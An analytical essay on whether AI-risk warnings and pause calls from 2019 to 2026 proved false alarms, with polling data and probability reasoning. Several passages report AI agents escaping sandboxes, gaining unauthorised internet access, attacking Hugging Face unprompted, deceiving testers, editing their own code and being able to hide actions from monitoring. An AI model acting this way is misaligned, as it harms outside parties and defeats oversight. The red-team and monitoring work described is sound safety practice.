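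A warning that harm is possible differs from a forecast of harm, so it isn't necessarily a false alarm if no harm follows. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor says that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe, and the patient takes it and is fine. The same happens with 250 mg and then 500 mg. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor never made a failed prediction, since he said only that each dose might be dangerous.

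The argument works when the danger grows at each step, as it does with increasing doses of a drug and probably does with more capable AI. It does not apply to someone who warns before every election that the winner will become a dictator, because that risk does not keep rising.

The higher the chance of harm a warner gave, the more a quiet outcome should count against them. Suppose a listener is equally inclined to believe a warner and a sceptic who sees no chance of harm. If the warner put the chance at 10% and no harm comes, the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to 47% (0.9 / (0.9 + 1)). If the warner put it at 90%, that confidence should fall to 9%. When the warner gives no number, supporters will assume a low one and opponents a high one.

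Here is how six well-known AI warnings fare:

| Warning | Claim | Deadline | Did anyone act? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 staged release, 2019 | People might misuse the model for spam and fake news | None | Yes, OpenAI delayed the full release | No strong evidence of misuse after nine months |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Powerful AI can pose profound risks | None | No | Training continued, without catastrophe |
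| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses some risk of human extinction | None | It asked for no particular action | Nothing that settles the claim |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The next models might be dangerous | None | No, the governor vetoed it | Nothing that settles the claim |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The world lacks the tools to slow AI | None | Unclear | Too early to judge |
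| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Rogue AI agents could do enormous economic damage | March to September 2027 | Partly | The deadline has not passed |

Only the pause letter asked developers to stop any training. Amodei asked them to slow down without halting training. The others were a company's own delay, a statement of priorities, a testing law and a request for tools.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage of text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It gave no odds or date, but promised to discuss its strategy again in six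 months.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. The February version was 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November.

The evidence OpenAI gathered along the way was mixed. In August, it reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. More than five groups had already reproduced the model. By November, researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on. Still, OpenAI had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

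OpenAI's warning comes close to a false alarm, but it had no deadline, so nobody can score it as firmly as a tornado warning. The delay probably doesn't explain the lack of misuse, since other groups had the technology and some had released larger models after August. Still, two teams that built similar systems also held back their largest versions, so the precaution may have extended beyond OpenAI. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable, and if that is right, the warning was early rather than mistaken.

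Critics still cite GPT-2 as a model whose makers thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI feared spam and fake articles, and its precaution delayed one model by nine months. The delay also led OpenAI to conclude that staged releases and research partnerships were worth repeating.

### The two statements of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

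The signatories wrote that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They gave no date by which any of this would happen. The six months they proposed was time for writing rules, so it is not a forecast that anyone can check.

The Future of Life Institute also admitted doubt about its assumption that AI could match people at almost any task sooner than many expected. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), published nine days later. It expected the wider reforms it wanted to take longer than six months. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped with the letter and signed it, stressed that it concerned only systems that nobody had yet developed.

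*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* records that labs did not adopt the pause and research continued. If the signatories had given a dated forecast, events would have tested it fairly, because no precaution affected the outcome. But nobody learned what benefits or drawbacks a pause would have had. For example, the institute's claim that six months was too short for other countries to catch up remains untested.

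A critic can reasonably say that the word "immediately" implied more urgency than events have justified. The call could have been premature even if the danger is real.

Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability or date for extinction and asked for no particular policy.

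The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) says the concern was "advanced, future AI systems". The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared AI with pandemics before COVID-19 and said it was not too early to put safeguards in place. Even several years without a catastrophe cannot refute a claim like this. Separately, Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that forecast wrong until 2043.

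### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers to test the largest new AI models for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to Astral Codex Ten, the bill covered models slightly larger than any that existed. Some opponents argued that safety advocates had already been wrong twice, because they had worried about models that took 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, then 10^24, and both had turned out to be safe. The post replies with the story of the doctor and the drug. Someone can want to check each larger model for danger without predicting that the next one will be dangerous.

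But opponents had a point about some earlier proposals. In a 2023 report, The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, classed models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 operations as ones that could threaten humanity's existence if their goals went badly wrong. It wanted developers to stop work on, or even withdraw, any such model they could not show was "absolutely trustworthy". Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Meta's Llama 2, which the public could already download, was trained with more than 10^23 operations.

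The bottom threshold in The Future Society's recommendation was too low. The cost–loss rule justifies such expensive measures only if harm is fairly likely, and people were already using models above this threshold without disaster. Advising caution about models just above the threshold may be reasonable, but demanding the same expensive measures for them as for models far above it is not.

### Warnings in 2026

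In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacked the "technical and governance tools" to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They were particularly concerned about AI that automates AI research. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that recent government restrictions on new models might be the reason. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, supports the request and interprets it as preparation for future coordination.

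An uneventful 2027 could not make this letter a false alarm, because its main claim is about the present. Others shared that claim. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that AI might soon need to slow down, but that no single lab could risk slowing down alone.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei was one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement and had signed the extinction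 statement, so he has been warning about AI for longer than most.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he warned that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful agents with the wrong goals could create lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is the only one of the six warnings with a deadline, which falls between March and September 2027.

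Amodei's warning will still be hard to score. If the damage does not happen, his defenders can say that agents were not yet "sufficiently powerful", or that he said only that it could happen. A listener who began with 50% confidence in the warning should then drop to 44% if Amodei meant a 20% chance, and to 17% if he meant 80%.

Companies and governments have also acted on only part of his advice. He proposed independent evaluators inside each AI company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk endorsed the essay but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally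 Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. If nothing terrible happens by September 2027, supporters can credit the evaluators, while opponents can say there was never any danger.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objected to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. If so, he is warning partly to help prevent the disaster, and a good outcome can't show whether he was right.

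### Pauses after agents escaped

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic, which also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

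Both companies paused because agents had already broken out, not because of a forecast. The harm that prompted the pauses was not in doubt, so the companies could only have been wrong about whether continuing would have led to more.

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

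This is good evidence that the pause was worthwhile, since it exposed real weaknesses and took only a week and a half, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

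A pause like this is easier to judge than a six-month, industry-wide halt because it had a specific purpose. OpenAI stopped to look for holes, so outsiders can ask how many it found and whether it closed them. The pause also showed that a company can stop on its own for 11 days, though this is weak evidence that one could do so for a year.

### Searches for failed warnings

At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because AI systems kept coming out and the world hadn't ended. Around that time, one advocate asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved false. None of the replies contained one.

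The search was limited, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the advocate's followers were mostly sympathetic. It turned up The Future Society's low threshold and an accusation, which the advocate could not verify, that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above 10^23 operations risked causing human extinction. If StopAI did say this, it was a false alarm, though from the fringe of the movement. After several people asked whether safety advocates had raised a false alarm about an earlier GPT model, another AI researcher could not recall a case.

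The answer depends heavily on what counts as a false alarm. Forecasters score a tornado warning as false if no tornado comes, even though they never said one was certain. Someone who applied that looser standard to AI would probably count the GPT-2 warning as a false alarm, even though OpenAI set no deadline for the harm it warned about. The advocate counted only specific predictions that failed, which excludes almost everything people have said about AI, including most of the statements critics object to.

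Critics also point to older scares. Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist, said at the same summit that people had thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. The advocate found that Victorian doctors feared train travel could drive passengers mad, and that New Yorkers protested against overhead electric wires after several deaths. But there was no credible claim that either technology would wipe out humanity. Past panics are a reason to examine new fears, but they don't show whether a particular fear is justified.

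Other critics think the warnings serve the people who make them. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that AI executives were pointing at an imaginary monster to distract the public from data theft, energy use and bias. Goudarzi (2023), who quoted her in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asked why companies kept releasing and improving a technology that frightened them.

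Goudarzi also wrote that large language models were not very good at innovating. That claim has held up poorly. By September 2026 Alberto was citing an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, as a sign of how fast the field was moving. Like people who issue warnings, those who dismiss them make predictions and rarely give odds or dates.

Suspicion of self-interest returned in 2026. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his essay, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Alberto, who took Amodei at his word, noted that some readers saw a marketing ploy. A joint slowdown might also suit Anthropic and OpenAI, since they are ahead and would probably stay there. Someone can profit from a warning and still be right, but an audience may discount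 the warning anyway, as the office worker discounted the manager's evacuation orders.

### Could anyone make a pause call that can be scored?

The advocate who searched for failed predictions suggested that warners stress their uncertainty and make fewer forecasts with dates, so that opponents have less to attack. But the same advocate said it will be fair to conclude that the movement cried wolf if AI capable of overpowering humanity has not arrived by about 2035. Other advocates doubt that hedged language will ever move politicians.

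People who warn without giving dates avoid making predictions that fail, but they also can't earn credit for being right. The Future of Life Institute's signatories wrote in 2023 about losing control of AI, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company. The signatories cannot count that as a successful forecast, since almost anyone could have said that something would go wrong eventually. Unlike the advocate, the researcher who could not recall any crying wolf wanted people to keep detailed records of predictions and score them.

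A call to pause AI could be scored if it included the harm, a date, and the odds with and without the pause. For example, the warner might say that if companies carry on as they are, there is a 10% chance that AI agents acting without permission will do more than $100 billion of damage by September 2027, and that outside limits on training would cut the chance to 3%. People could then score whichever forecast matched what the companies did.

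One such call would still prove little, just as one dry day proves little about a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of rain. Out of 30 separate calls with the same odds, about three should come true. If none did, listeners would have good reason to doubt the warners, because 30 sound forecasts of 10% would all miss only about 4% of the time. The weather service issues enough tornado warnings to make this check easy, but people have made only a handful of prominent calls to slow AI since 2019.

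## Have earlier warnings made people less willing to believe new ones about AI?

People can stop listening to someone's warnings even if nobody can show that the earlier ones were wrong. There is little evidence that this has happened with AI. Americans' concern that AI might end humanity fell after the 2023 pause letter but had mostly recovered by mid-2025. By September 2026, about half of Americans wanted a pause. We can't tell from the polls whether concern would have been higher without the earlier warnings.

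### What critics say has happened

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, is about to arrive. He thinks such talk draws attention away from present problems such as cybercrime and faked pornography. He also predicts that it may make later warnings less credible, leaving the world in "a boy-who-cried wolf situation" when real AGI comes.

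Others say the damage has already been done. According to a remark in Middle Layer's *Where Did All the AI Doomers Go?*, everyone who called for a pause in 2023 seemed embarrassed after they lost the fight and nothing bad happened. In February 2026, Creative Collaboration's *The AI industry has a big Chicken Little problem* compared the industry to the hen who thinks the sky is falling, in response to an essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer that likened the state of AI to the weeks before the COVID-19 pandemic. But the essay's 42 million views on X suggest that earlier warnings had not stopped people from reading a new one, although many of them may not have believed it.

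Critics also continue to accuse AI companies of issuing warnings as advertising. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts them with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about potential future risks. Suspicion of the companies' motives gives people less reason to discount a warning from an academic who has no product to sell.

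None of these writers measured whether people now believe warnings less.

### Concern about human extinction

In April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. MarketingProfs reported the result of a third poll a year later, and YouGov (2025) reported the results of two more.

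| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Polls of about 1,100 people, like the one in late 2024, have a margin of error of around 4 percentage points. The ten-point fall from April 2023 is therefore too large to be chance, and a cry-wolf effect would produce such a fall. The six-point rise in 2025 is only just too large to be chance.

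Fading attention could explain the fall equally well. YouGov first polled people when the pause letter was in the news, so concern may have been unusually high. People may since have stopped thinking about extinction without deciding that the warnings were wrong. In late 2024, concern was higher, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, and they had probably heard more of the earlier warnings than most.

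According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had lived through the same warnings and the same lack of catastrophe, so if the warners' record were the main influence, both should have moved in the same direction. But the groups may have heard about the warnings from different sources, and by 2026 a Republican president was opposing a slowdown.

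Public concern about AI in general has not declined. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has since been 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. These results are weak evidence about belief in catastrophic warnings, because someone worried about a chatbot replacing their child's teacher could give this answer without having heard of the pause letter.

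Other repeated polls found rising concern:

| Pollster | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024) | 46% (April 2026) |
| Fox News | Extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Quinnipiac | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) |
| Lowy Institute, Australia | AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 52% (2024) | 64% (2026) |

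The later figures come from YouGov (2026), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Support for slowing down

Pollsters have rarely repeated the same question about slowing AI. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. In the Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

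The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a survey of 2,064 US adults that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026, after Amodei's essay. In that survey, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted to continue and 22% did not know, while 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Later that month, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% thought it too slow (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

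Support for a pause was similar in Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany, where Public First asked the same question. It ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report.

The 2023 and 2026 polls asked different questions, so the drop from 72% to 48% does not show that people lost interest in slowing AI. The 2026 question was about a pause, which is a stronger demand than slowing down, and only that question set the demand against the benefits of continuing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 adults, taken a few days after Politico's, in which very few people wanted to stop AI completely and most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Some of the people who told Politico's pollsters they wanted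 a pause probably also want to beat China, and might change their minds if a minister or senator told them they had to choose.

Concern about AI also doesn't necessarily lead to a response. In a poll in May and June 2026, only 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, according to The Argument. A voter who believes the warnings but votes on the price of food gives politicians little reason to act on them.

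### Why the polls cannot isolate the effect

AI and the news about it changed greatly between 2023 and 2026. In 2023, few people had used a chatbot for long. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked an outside company and the head of a leading AI company had called for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University polls also found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

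Any of these changes could have hidden a loss of credibility. Suppose that warnings that didn't come true had lowered concern by 5 points, while the new incidents and job fears had raised it by 15. Pollsters would find a 10-point rise, the same rise they would find if the earlier warnings had done no harm and everything else had added 10 points.

Public reactions to individual warnings are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, a warning about an AI apocalypse by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, went viral. Fortune (2026) compared this with the muted response to Geoffrey Hinton's warning when he quit Google in May 2023, and to the departures of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike from OpenAI a year later. In 2023 most people were still astonished by ChatGPT, and data centres were not yet a political issue. By 2026 many communities opposed data centres, so Coxon had an audience that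 was already angry at the industry. This explanation is plausible, though it was made after the fact. If it is right, a warning's success may depend more on timing than on whether earlier warnings came true.

Pollsters also ask people about AI, not about the people who warn of it. Someone can think Amodei's warnings are marketing and still fear AI. The closest repeated measure of trust in the people giving warnings is from Gallup (2026), which asks whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who said "a lot" or "some" fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The AI Policy Institute's poll found in 2023 that 82% of voters did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. This distrust existed before anyone could call the pause letter a false alarm, and it seems to make people want more regulation.

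The research site Our World in Data notes that long-running, comparable polls on AI are rare, which makes this question harder to answer. Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people each year which warnings they remember, whether they think those warnings were wrong, and how they view the latest one.

### Experiments on AI risk messages

Experimenters can hold events constant by showing different messages to randomly chosen groups on the same day. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three online experiments of this kind with 10,800 participants. People saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present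 harms. This counts against Marcus's worry that extreme warnings distract people from everyday problems, at least over the few minutes of a survey.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, taken before and after they heard arguments about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The researchers asked how great people thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved, and compared people who already knew the subject with those who did not. But the researchers had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who choose to attend a talk on AI risk may be unusually open to the arguments.

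Neither study varied the warner's past record, and nobody appears to have published an experiment on AI warnings that does. A simple one would have everyone read the same new warning, after telling a randomly chosen half that its author had called for a pause three years earlier and that no disaster had followed. The difference in belief between the two groups would measure how much the earlier call reduced the new warning's credibility, at least among people who had just been reminded of it. The nearest evidence is the British experiment on seasonal forecasts, where a run of false alarms slightly weakened people's response. But those participants soon learned whether each forecast was right, while people who hear AI warnings rarely find out.

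### How leaders answered in 2026

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to lead and fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times and The Blaze. He did not base his refusal on the failure of earlier warnings.

Opponents of a slowdown were already citing foreign competition in 2023. Vox reported that year that Sam Altman thought Americans should cheer for OpenAI's success over that of authoritarian governments, and that Brad Smith of Microsoft feared China would race ahead. They had no failed pause call to cite at that point. Since leaders gave much the same reason before and after the 2023 letter went unheeded, a poor record of past warnings is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a pause.

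Altman moved the other way, and in September 2026 both he and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call. The earlier warnings had evidently not stopped either man from taking a new one seriously. Both run AI companies, so they can judge the technology for themselves, as air traffic controllers can check an alert against their screens.

Some politicians accepted the warnings. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, joined the calls for a pause in her annual speech. According to Digi24, she reasoned that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too. She treated the industry's involvement as a reason to believe the warnings, whereas Kayser-Bril treats it as a reason for suspicion. She also changed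 her position even though the European Union had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI.

The reasons people give in public are imperfect evidence of their private ones. A politician who thinks AI warnings are hype may prefer to talk about China because that sounds more responsible and offends fewer voters.

### Does a run of early alarms count against the next one?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that when a danger grows over time, a run of early alarms is no evidence that it will never arrive. His examples include a doctor whose patient keeps raising the dose and the weapons that the United States has sent to Ukraine. After each new type of weapon, commentators pointed out that Russia had not started a world war and concluded that the people who feared one were wrong. Alexander supposes that those people had put the chance of a nuclear strike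 at 2% per weapon. Three deliveries without a strike should then lower a listener's confidence in them only from 50% to 48.5%.

Alexander admits he made this mistake himself. Critics had called Joe Biden demented in 2020 and 2022, and each time a good public performance seemed to prove them wrong. By 2024 Alexander had stopped taking the claim seriously. He thinks he should have remembered that a man of Biden's age has about a 4% chance of developing dementia each year, so there was about an 8% chance that Biden had developed it in the two years since Alexander last checked.

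False alarms can make the next warning more credible. Suppose AI is certain to become dangerous at one of the next ten generations of models, and each is equally likely. The chance that it happens at the first generation is 10%. If the first three turn out to be safe, the danger must begin at one of the remaining seven, so the chance that it begins at the fourth is about 14%.

A listener who doubts that the danger exists should react differently. Suppose he starts with a 50% chance that none of the ten generations will be dangerous. After three safe generations, his estimate of the chance that any of the ten will be dangerous should fall from 50% to 41%, but his estimate for the next generation should rise slightly, from 5% to about 6%. He can reasonably become more sceptical of the warners' overall view without becoming more relaxed about the next model.

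A critic can accept all this arithmetic and still oppose a pause, because a call to pause concerns the next few months. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI still could not do serious harm in the year 2500. Few people would dispute that, but a danger that is certain to arrive within five centuries may be very unlikely to arrive this year. Warnings issued before every new model, whatever the evidence, don't help listeners judge whether this year is more dangerous than any other. Listeners who heeded them all would have to pause at every generation.

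Alexander partly concedes the point when he recommends that people start with their own estimate of how the danger grows and treat warnings as reminders of it, instead of changing their minds each time someone raises an alarm. False alarms will not lull someone who follows this advice, but a new call for a pause will not move them much either unless the caller has new evidence. Amodei could point to new evidence, an attack that AI agents had already carried out.

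### Can weak early incidents dull concern?

In *The Lemoine Effect*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that early alarms about AI make later ones harder to raise. They say the most easily alarmed person always raises a concern too early. Other people correctly dismiss it because the technology is still weak, but they get used to dismissing it and continue to do so after the technology has improved.

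The name comes from Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA program was sentient. Science fiction treats a machine's claim to have feelings as a turning point, but real programs made such claims while imitating human writing. AI companies responded by training or instructing their models to say less about having feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that Lemoine was right, but they think it will now be harder for anyone to raise the question.

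Yudkowsky and Soares say that incidents of dangerous behaviour by AI models have also left researchers "inoculated against concern". Models have deceived the researchers testing them, and one system tried to change its own code to give itself more time for a task. These incidents were small, often took place in contrived tests, and may have been closer to role-play than to scheming. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. They predict that when AI systems try a little harder, "it won't be news".

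This differs from the cry-wolf effect because the incidents really happened. People would ignore a serious danger because they had grown used to smaller ones, so even someone whose warnings had never been wrong could be ignored.

Events in 2026 fit the prediction poorly. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their agents broke out, so the people closest to the technology still reacted despite years of weak incidents. But Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that a much more blatant sign might have an effect, and the attack on Hugging Face was much more blatant than a laboratory test. Nobody knows whether researchers would have acted sooner without the earlier incidents. Regular surveys asking the same AI researchers how worried they are, before and after each incident, would help answer that.

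Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a shock leads to useful action only if people have already begun to worry and have plans ready, which is a reason to raise alarms early. Their example is COVID-19, which did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as the cause. If they are right, a pause call that nobody heeds can still prepare some of its audience to act after a later incident. That benefit would offset some or all of the call's damage to credibility, but neither effect has been measured for AI.

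## How far does the tornado evidence carry over to AI warnings?

The tornado research makes it reasonable to suspect that a call to pause AI that proved to be a false alarm would weaken the next one, but nobody can use its figures to estimate by how much. Some differences between tornado warnings and pause calls would make the effect larger for AI, and others would make it smaller. The last column of this table gives a judgment on whether the tornado figures are likely to be too low or too high as a guide to the damage from one false alarm about AI.

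| Feature | Tornado warnings | Calls to pause AI | Tornado figures for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About 12 in five years in a typical southeastern county | A handful of prominent ones since 2019 | Probably too low |
| Checking | Within hours, by a fixed rule | After years, if ever | Probably too high, except for opponents of a pause |
| Cost of acting | About half an hour, paid by the household at risk | Large, paid mainly by the companies and countries that stop | Too low for leaders who are close to agreeing |
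| Who must act | Many households, each on its own | A few companies and governments, together | Too high for companies, perhaps too low for a joint pause |
| Who warns | One public agency | Academics, campaigners and company heads | Unclear |
| Hazard | Much the same from year to year | Probably growing | Too high, if people reason well |
| Chances to regain trust | Hundreds of correct warnings a year | Few, perhaps none before the worst event | Probably too low |

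### How often warnings come and how clearly they fail

One more false alarm hardly changes a forecaster's record. Suppose nine of a county's 12 tornado warnings were false. Another false alarm would raise the false alarm ratio from 75% to 77%. If sheltering falls by six percentage points for every ten-point rise in the ratio, as the telephone interviews implied, it would fall by about one point.

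If a campaign group has made two pause calls and one has proved false, a false third call would raise its false alarm ratio from 50% to 67%. The same rule would then cut the response by ten points. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for so few warnings, but a listener who has heard only two or three calls will probably give each one more weight.

Calls to pause AI are rare, so people also have time to forget them. The economists who studied tornado casualties counted false alarms from only the previous year or two, so their results can't show how long the loss of credibility lasts. The 2023 pause letter came three and a half years before Amodei's essay, and many people who heard about the essay had probably forgotten the letter or never knew of it.

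The National Weather Service can score a tornado warning as soon as it expires, but most calls to pause AI have had no deadline, so it is harder to show that they were false alarms. That should limit the damage to their credibility, since false alarms did the most harm where they were plainly false, as in Carnation.

But without a rule for when a warning counts as false, listeners decide for themselves. Someone who opposes a pause can call the warning false after one uneventful year, while a supporter can keep waiting. Trust might therefore fall only slightly on average but sharply among opponents, whom the next person to call for a pause most needs to persuade.

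### What acting costs

Sheltering is such a small burden compared with a death that a household can discount a warning heavily and still have good reason to heed it. Pausing AI is a far greater burden, so a small loss of belief can change the decision. Suppose a warning normally persuades people that the chance of harm is 10%, and an earlier false alarm cuts this to 7%. A family with a cost–loss ratio of 1% should act either way. A minister with a ratio of 8% would have acted before the false alarm but now will not. A president with a ratio of 30% would have refused in both cases.

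Lost credibility therefore matters most among people who were only just persuaded, and much less among leaders who reject a pause because they fear losing to China.

A family that shelters from a tornado gets the protection itself, but a company that stops training AI falls behind its rivals while everyone shares the benefit of any disaster it averts. The company therefore has a motive to doubt the warning, and an earlier false alarm gives it a respectable excuse. Tornado surveys probably capture little of this kind of doubt, because a household gains only half an hour by ignoring a warning.

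### Who has to act, and who is warning

If the share of families who shelter falls by six points, six families in a hundred are less safe and the rest are as safe as before. A joint pause, however, can collapse if one large company refuses. Suppose five companies each have a 90% chance of agreeing, and each decides independently. The chance that all five agree is 59% (0.9^5). If a false alarm cuts each company's chance by six points, to 84%, the chance that all five agree falls to 42%. Real companies watch one another and tend to agree or refuse together, so the drop would be smaller than these 17 points, but it could still exceed six.

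A cry-wolf effect is likely to be stronger among legislators and voters than inside AI companies. The companies employ people who can examine the systems themselves, while legislators and voters have to rely more on the warner's reputation.

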